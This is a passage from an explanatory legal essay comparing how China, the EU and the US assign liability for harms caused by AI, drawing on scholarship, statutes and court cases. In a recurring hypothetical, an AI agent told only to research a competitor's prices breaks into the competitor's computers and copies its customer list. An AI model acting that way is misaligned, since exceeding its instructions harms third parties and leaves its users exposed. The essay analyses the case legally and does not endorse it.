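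Liu Xianquan cites what appears to be the same operation, a heart-valve repair in Britain, as an example of a robot's mistake. But a surgeon operates the da Vinci system from a console, so the machine made no decision that it could be blamed for. Liu Yanhong makes a similar criticism of lawyers who say a robot killed a worker at a German Volkswagen plant in 2015, although the machine was ordinary automated equipment. Such loose descriptions already draw attention away from the people involved, and a machine defendant would make this easier. For the same reason, Pi (2021), in *On the Criminal Law Issues of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, denies that medical AI can be an independent subject of medical crimes.

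Treating AI as an offender would not necessarily free developers, users or companies from liability. Liu Xianquan would convict developers and users alongside a strong AI that acted together with them, and Chinese courts already punish companies and their managers for the same crime. The danger lies in harder cases, where a company claims that its model acted alone. Prosecutors would need the company's own records to disprove this, and the company would have much more reason to make the claim if the AI itself could be held criminally responsible.

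### Positions in between

Some scholars accept that AI can act in a legal sense but not that it can be guilty. Wu Yisen calls AI a "behavioural subject". Chinese law already separates acting from guilt when an adult sends a ten-year-old to steal, since the child commits the act but the adult is criminally responsible.

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to find out why a competitor's prices are lower, and the agent breaks into the competitor's computers and copies its customer list. If the agent is merely a tool, there is no obvious legal basis for finding that it exceeded its instructions, because a tool cannot do that. Wu would apply the rules on joint crime, under which a participant is normally not liable for a partner's unplanned extra crime. The shop owner would then not be responsible for the break-in.

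Wu adds that, unless the legislature recognises AI as a criminal subject, the people behind it must bear vicarious responsibility, that is, responsibility for another's act. Criminal law needs to limit this strictly. If the shop owner had no reason to expect a break-in, convicting the owner solely for the agent's conduct would breach the principle that people answer only for their own guilt.

*确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (2024) proposes giving AI agents a limited status in civil law, similar to that of children, with guardianship rules governing their relations with the people around them. Under the Civil Code, a guardian pays for harm that a child causes even without being at fault, although a careful guardian may pay less. An AI's guardian would therefore have a heavier burden than under the ordinary fault rule. The proposal does little to resolve criminal liability, since parents do not become guilty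 of their children's crimes. Yang Jianmin rejects limited legal personality for generative AI, arguing that its autonomy is too limited for the status to have any effect.

### How common is the refusal?

Scholars almost all agree that present-day, or "weak", AI cannot be an offender. Liu Renwen reported this near-consensus in 2020, and Liu Xianquan shares the view. Court decisions are consistent with it. The courts that convicted the people behind Alien Chat and the Yuyao image service considered only human conduct, and in a civil case the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the idea that a chatbot could make a promise of its own.

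Most Chinese criminal-law scholars probably refuse to treat strong AI as an offender, but the evidence for this comes from scholars' descriptions of the debate and their published articles, which are less reliable than a survey. Ren and Nie argued in 2024 that strong AI is unlikely to arrive and that its abilities would have no meaning in criminal law even if it did. Liu Renwen lists several scholars besides Liu Xianquan who support treating strong AI as an offender. Ye's complaint also suggests that the majority is less firm than it looks, because some scholars reject AI offenders only until the technology improves.

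Much of the recent work has turned to the more practical question of how to judge the people who build and run AI. Yu Chong, in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, dismisses some of the older debate as "science-fiction criminal law" and says courts should judge the developer's conduct, not the machine's. Zhou Guangquan (2026), in *人工智能时代的过失犯论*, starts from the premise that using AI always involves humans, so the real problem is the mixture of human and machine decisions.

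### Where responsibility goes instead

Liu Xianquan's scheme for weak AI is a useful guide to who is responsible today because it does not depend on his views about the future.

| Situation | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|
| System built only for crime, and the user knows this | Intentional crime | Intentional crime |
| System built only for crime, but the user thinks it lawful | Intentional crime | Negligent crime if the user had a duty to foresee the harm, otherwise none |
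| Lawful system that the user misuses | None | Intentional or negligent crime |
| Careless design flaw that the user knowingly exploits | Negligent crime | Intentional crime |
| Careless design flaw and careless use | Negligent crime | Negligent crime |
| Harm from technical limits that nobody could foresee | None | None |

The last row is the responsibility gap, but other gaps arise even when someone was careless. In the case of the shop owner's agent, the offence of illegally obtaining computer data requires intention. The owner asked only for lawful research. If the provider's staff merely failed to test whether the agent would break into computer systems, they were negligent but did not commit this offence. But if their records show that they had seen the agent do this before and left it running to keep customers, that would amount to intention.

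A third gap concerns proof. Liu and Xu, in *The Structural Dilemma of AI-Driven Cybercrime*, describe how responsibility becomes diluted because the conduct and the harm may be far apart in time and place, the chain of causes is opaque, and many people contribute to the result. A provider might blame the company that trained the model, which might blame the user's prompt.

Zhou would narrow these gaps for deaths and injuries, where the Criminal Law does punish negligence. In his view, developers must have been able to foresee a danger in general terms, which requires more than a vague sense of unease but less than foreseeing the particular accident. Their main duty is then to gather information about the risks and design safeguards in advance that are reasonable for the technology of the time. He also accepts that society permits some risk and that people may normally rely on others to act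 properly. Under this theory, a provider that had tested its medical chatbot for dangerous doses would usually avoid criminal liability even if one rare error killed a patient, but a provider that had never tested doses would not.

Product crimes are less useful. Huang Chenchen argues that producers of defective AI goods can commit the offence of making products that fail safety standards, but noted in 2020 that China had no complete set of such standards for AI. It is also doubtful whether a chatbot is a product.

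If an AI agent copied a competitor's customer list, convicting the AI would give the court a defendant, but it would not compensate the competitor or give the provider a reason to test more carefully. Fault liability and administrative penalties can do both, at least when someone was careless.

Liu Renwen proposes dealing with the remaining danger without blaming anyone. If an AI system had seriously harmed people and evidence showed that it would continue to do so, the judicial authorities could consult technical experts and order the danger removed. This resembles the compulsory treatment of the man who mistook his neighbour for a wolf. The proposal would add little for a chatbot that runs on a provider's servers, because regulators can already order the provider to correct or suspend it. It would matter more for an open-weight model running as an agent on private computers, which has no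 provider to order, although the authorities would still have to find the copies.

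## How do liability rules in Europe and the United States differ from China's?

Like China, the European Union and the United States hold people and companies responsible for what AI does, not the AI itself. They differ from China mainly in what an injured person has to prove and in whether the state checks a chatbot before the public can use it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies directly in all 27 EU member states and sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists the practices the Act bans, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. It also lists the "high-risk" uses that carry heavy duties, such as sorting job applications and scoring credit.

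A general chatbot is not normally high-risk under the EU AI Act. Article 50 requires its provider to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, and to mark generated content so that software can detect it. A company that builds a general-purpose model must also document it and publish a summary of the training data. The makers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

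The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed part of the AI Act in July 2026. Duties for free-standing high-risk systems now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. The transparency duties generally kept their date of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act that day.

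From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator breaches the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. China's Interim Measures contain no such exception for a provider whose safeguards were adequate but failed.

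Under the EU AI Act, fines for a banned practice can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act gives injured people no right to damages and, like the Interim Measures, leaves compensation to other laws.

### No-fault liability for software

The most important of those laws is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985. It keeps no-fault liability for defective products but counts software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The Hangzhou court that rejected a claim over a chatbot's hallucination classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product.

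A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Judges consider how people, including children, can be expected to use it and whether it can learn after release. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, whereas warnings were a large part of the provider's successful defence in the Hangzhou case.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

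1. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds.
2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
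4. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. Under the Supreme Court Opinions in China, a judge may, but need not, accept a claimant's assertion about records that a company withholds.

The Directive also settles a question that the Chinese court left open. If company B's companion app runs on company A's defective model, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. If B substantially modifies the model outside A's control, B counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. Free open-source software is exempt when its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

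In most EU member states, manufacturers keep a "development risk" defence for undiscoverable defects, much like the one in China's Product Quality Law. But if a chatbot runs on the provider's own servers, the defect must remain undiscoverable for as long as the provider controls the chatbot. The provider would therefore probably have no defence for a flaw that nobody could have found at launch but that researchers described a year later.

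### Is a wrong answer a defect or just information?

The Directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and loss of private data. Purely financial loss, breach of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves, and companies cannot claim.

In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council set a stricter limit by stating that information is not a product and that the rules do not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, which caused a reader's skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

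A provider could argue that a chatbot's advice to eat a poisonous mushroom is no different from the newspaper's sentence. The injured user could reply that the newspaper only printed what a person had written, while the chatbot's software composed its advice as it ran. The preamble also makes a manufacturer liable when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The user's argument seems stronger, because a rule that covered AI systems but not their answers would leave out most of what chatbots do. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the point, so it is uncertain how much of the Directive applies to chatbots.

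### Which countries are ready

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that by about August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting theirs. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its act in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria had consulted on a draft, but that its government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

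A directive does not by itself bind private companies. An Austrian injured by an app in January would have to rely on the old act, ask the court to interpret it in line with the Directive, or sue the state for its delay in implementing the Directive.

National laws will also vary. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), Finland's draft has no development risk defence, while Germany and the Netherlands keep it. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on each country's law.

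The new rules apply only to products first marketed after 8 December 2026, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change came through a software update or the system's own continued learning. Chatbots that launched years ago could therefore come under the Directive with their next major model. Lawyers will probably argue about which updates are substantial.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

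In 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped people harmed by AI obtain evidence and would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases. The proposal mattered most for harms that product law leaves out, such as discrimination. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

Members of the European Parliament are now arguing about whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes "we never call it innovative". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act does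 not provide for compensation, which is the purpose of the proposal, so her answer does not address it. The Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal, and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from developer to user, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

### German rulings on false statements

For now, claims over a chatbot's false statements depend on national law. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, falsely posted on the social network X that the campaign group Campact was financed with taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. The Munich court took a similar view in the Google case.

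Neither German nor Chinese law generally requires fault for an order to stop a false statement. But the Hamburg court treated the company as the speaker from the start, while Article 7 of the Supreme Court Opinions makes a Chinese provider liable mainly for what it does after a complaint. The Nanjing judgment against Baidu is closer to the German approach.

### Section 230 and generated text

The United States has no general AI statute and no national rule on civil liability for AI. Zhao notes that its courts apply existing state law case by case, whereas China's Supreme People's Court has set one default rule nationwide.

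In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It protects a forum from a defamation claim over a user's post even if the forum knew about the post and left it up. A Chinese or European forum in that position would lose its protection. Section 230's exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

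Section 230's protection ends if the service is itself "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A provider could argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written, and American courts have protected search engines that showed misleading extracts from websites. But a language model writes new sentences. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. In a 2023 hearing, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that AI-created content goes beyond what the statute protects.

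Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's provider may depend on the output. The provider has a reasonable claim to protection if the chatbot accurately quotes a defamatory article, but if it invents a robbery, the false statement has no other author. The question still appears to be open, partly because companies have been slow to rely on the statute. OpenAI and Character Technologies, the defendants in the two cases below, both relied on other defences. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. That argument is awkward to combine with Section 230, which applies only if the words are someone else's.

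### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its output included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzling money. The journalist soon discovered the error and did not publish the claim. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before trial. It found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings about errors and the journalist's own knowledge. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. Because he was a public figure, he also had to show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and he could not. He admitted he had suffered no actual loss.

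The reasoning is very close to the Hangzhou court's, but it is less persuasive on the warnings because Walters, like the lawyer in Nanjing, was not the person being warned.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a character on the companion app Character.AI and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, where the founders had worked before and later returned.

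In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

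Judge Conway's distinction between design and expression resembles the EU's distinction between software and information. It also suggests that a family would do better to base its claim on missing safeguards than on particular sentences the chatbot produced. Zhao reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user. That case did not concern a chatbot, but its focus on addictive design fits companion apps well.

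### What the states and Congress are doing

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Providers must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for referring users to a crisis service in conversations about suicide. When a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. China's Human-like Interaction Measures are much stricter, for example by banning virtual partners for minors, but do not give users a similar right to sue.

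Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Section 230 is less of an obstacle to claims that a company misdescribed its product, because the company's advertising is plainly its own speech.

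Congress has not passed a law on developer liability. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI as of 4 December. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which would bring the United States closer to China's filing requirement. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

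Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish how the tools work and where they fail.

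### The three systems compared

| Question | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the injured person | Provider, developer or user, according to fault | Manufacturer, including the supplier of a defective model; others under national law | Whoever is liable under state law |
| Standard | Fault by default; presumed fault for personal data | No fault for defective software; fault or presumed fault for most other harm | Negligence or product liability; more for defamed public figures |
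| Proof | Claimant proves fault; judge may draw conclusions from withheld records | Court-ordered disclosure, then presumptions | Claimant proves the case, with broad access to the company's documents |
| Protection for online services | Until notice or obvious infringement | Until knowledge, for users' content only | Very broad for others' content; unclear for generated text |
| State check before launch | Security assessment and filing for most public chatbots | None for ordinary chatbots | None |
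| Minors | No virtual partners; minor mode | Ban on harmful exploitation of age | State laws such as California's |
| Crime | Courts have jailed providers over sexual chat | Mostly requires distribution | Few offences fit private chat |
| Can AI be liable? | No | No | No |

American procedure partly offsets the plaintiff's ordinary burden of proof. Before trial, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. A lawyer who finds an email in which engineers discussed a danger and ignored it has much of a negligence case. Lawyers often work for a share of the award, so a family can sue without paying them in advance.

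The EU's equivalent of China's safe harbour, in the Digital Services Act, protects a company from liability for storing users' content until it knows the content is illegal. This protection is hard to apply to a chatbot's output, because the output does not come from a user. The Court of Justice narrowed the protection in December 2025, when it held that an online marketplace could not use it to avoid data-protection duties over an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services.

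Criminal law differs most for private conversations. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, explains that in the EU only child sexual abuse material is criminal merely to create, while most other content offences require distribution. Panattoni thinks people who deliberately build a platform for fake nudes might still be guilty as accomplices of its users. The two people behind the Chinese companion app Alien Chat, who went to prison for selling explicit text to adults, would probably not face charges in most of Europe. In the United States, an obscenity statute could in theory apply, but prosecutions over written text for adults are rare.

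The systems also differ on whether a company can be convicted of a crime. German law fines companies but does not convict them. American federal law convicts a company when an employee commits a crime within the scope of their job and partly for the company's benefit, even against management's instructions. Chinese law is in between, since it can convict companies but prosecutors usually have to show a decision by management.

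### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they caused. The proposal concerned compensation, unlike the Chinese debate over whether a machine can be a criminal offender. The same resolution discussed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which could have paid for the damage.

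More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personality for robots in a 2018 open letter, partly because it could let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI did not need legal personality. That was the right conclusion for compensation, since insurance can pay victims just as well without the robot being a legal person. Many Chinese opponents of legal personality for AI also argue that it could let manufacturers escape blame. According to Panattoni, most criminal-law scholars would also not criminalise harms caused by AI, because it lacks moral agency.

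Some American states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood in advance, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property or marrying, and leave responsibility for harm with people and companies. These laws change little now, because no American court treats AI as a person. California's AB 316 is more useful to victims because it prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system acted autonomously.

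### An invented conviction in three countries

A recruiter asks a chatbot about a nurse, and it falsely replies that she was convicted of stealing drugs. She loses a job offer. When she finds out, she complains, and the provider corrects the answer within two days.

In China, the notice rule would help her little because all her loss came before the complaint. Like Lin, the trader in the mushroom example, she would have to prove that the provider took poor precautions, or bring a claim over inaccurate personal data, for which the law presumes fault.

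In Germany, product liability would not help her, because a lost job is neither an injury nor damage to property. She could get a court order against repetition without proving fault. Her best claim for damages is under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and makes the company pay unless it proves that it was not responsible for the event that caused the harm. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's data regulator on similar grounds after ChatGPT falsely described him as the murderer of his children.

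In Georgia, the nurse would have a stronger case than Walters did because she is a private person, the recruiter believed the answer, and she can prove her loss. She would still need to show negligence, and in Walters's case OpenAI persuaded the court that it had been careful. A jury would set any damages, which could far exceed China's cap for cases where the loss is unclear.

China is therefore not clearly more lenient on this harm. If a Chinese court accepted her data claim, she would be in nearly the same position as in Germany, but she would be worse off if it applied only the notice rule.

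### A dependent teenager in three countries

A 15-year-old boy spends four hours a day with a virtual girlfriend on a companion app that never asked his age. After six months, a doctor diagnoses him with depression.

Of the three jurisdictions, only China bans the AI girlfriend outright. Its regulator could punish the provider before anyone fell ill. But to get damages, the user's parents would have to prove fault, which the missing age check makes easy, and causation, which is harder.

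If the app reached the market after 8 December 2026, the parents would not need to prove fault under a German law based on the new Directive. They would argue that the public is entitled to expect a companion app to protect children, whose behaviour is foreseeable. If the causes were too complex to prove, they might need to show only that the app was a likely cause. Their claim would concern the app's design, so the exclusion of "information" would probably not defeat it. Without the diagnosis, the boy's dependence would not count as damage.

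In California, they could sue over the app's design, as Garcia did, and under SB 243 if the provider broke one of that law's rules. The missing reminders might not be a violation, because a provider must send them only to users it knows are minors, and this provider never asked his age. This is a serious weakness in the statute because it gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. In Germany, the AI Act's ban on exploiting a user's age could also apply, but regulators would have to prove that the app distorted his behaviour and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

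### Is China stricter?

China requires the provider of an ordinary chatbot to submit test results and wait for a filing number before opening to the public, which neither the EU nor the United States does. China also forbids far more content, much of it political, and its courts have imprisoned people for products that would probably be lawful elsewhere.

Chinese law is not stricter than EU law on every measure after release. The maximum fine for banned content is 10 million yuan, which would hurt a large company much less than the EU's maximum of 7% of worldwide turnover. In China, suspension of the service is probably a greater threat than the fine.

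On damages, the claim that China favours providers is correct for bodily and psychological injury. Suppose a provider tested its medical chatbot thoroughly, but a rare error led it to recommend ten times the safe dose and a patient was injured. In China the provider would probably pay nothing, because it was not at fault. In the EU it would probably pay if the court treated the answer as the behaviour of defective software, but probably not if the court treated it as information. The difference between the two systems here depends on how the Court of Justice reads one sentence in a preamble.

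The difference is smaller for careless providers. If a Chinese company ignored its testing duties, that is good evidence of fault, so the patient could win in both China and Europe. The comparison with the United States depends more on the size of awards. Chinese courts ordered only small payments in the two Ultraman cases and none in the Baidu case, while American juries can add punitive damages in serious cases. A provider that has passed every Chinese check could therefore still owe more to one family in California than to all its claimants in China.
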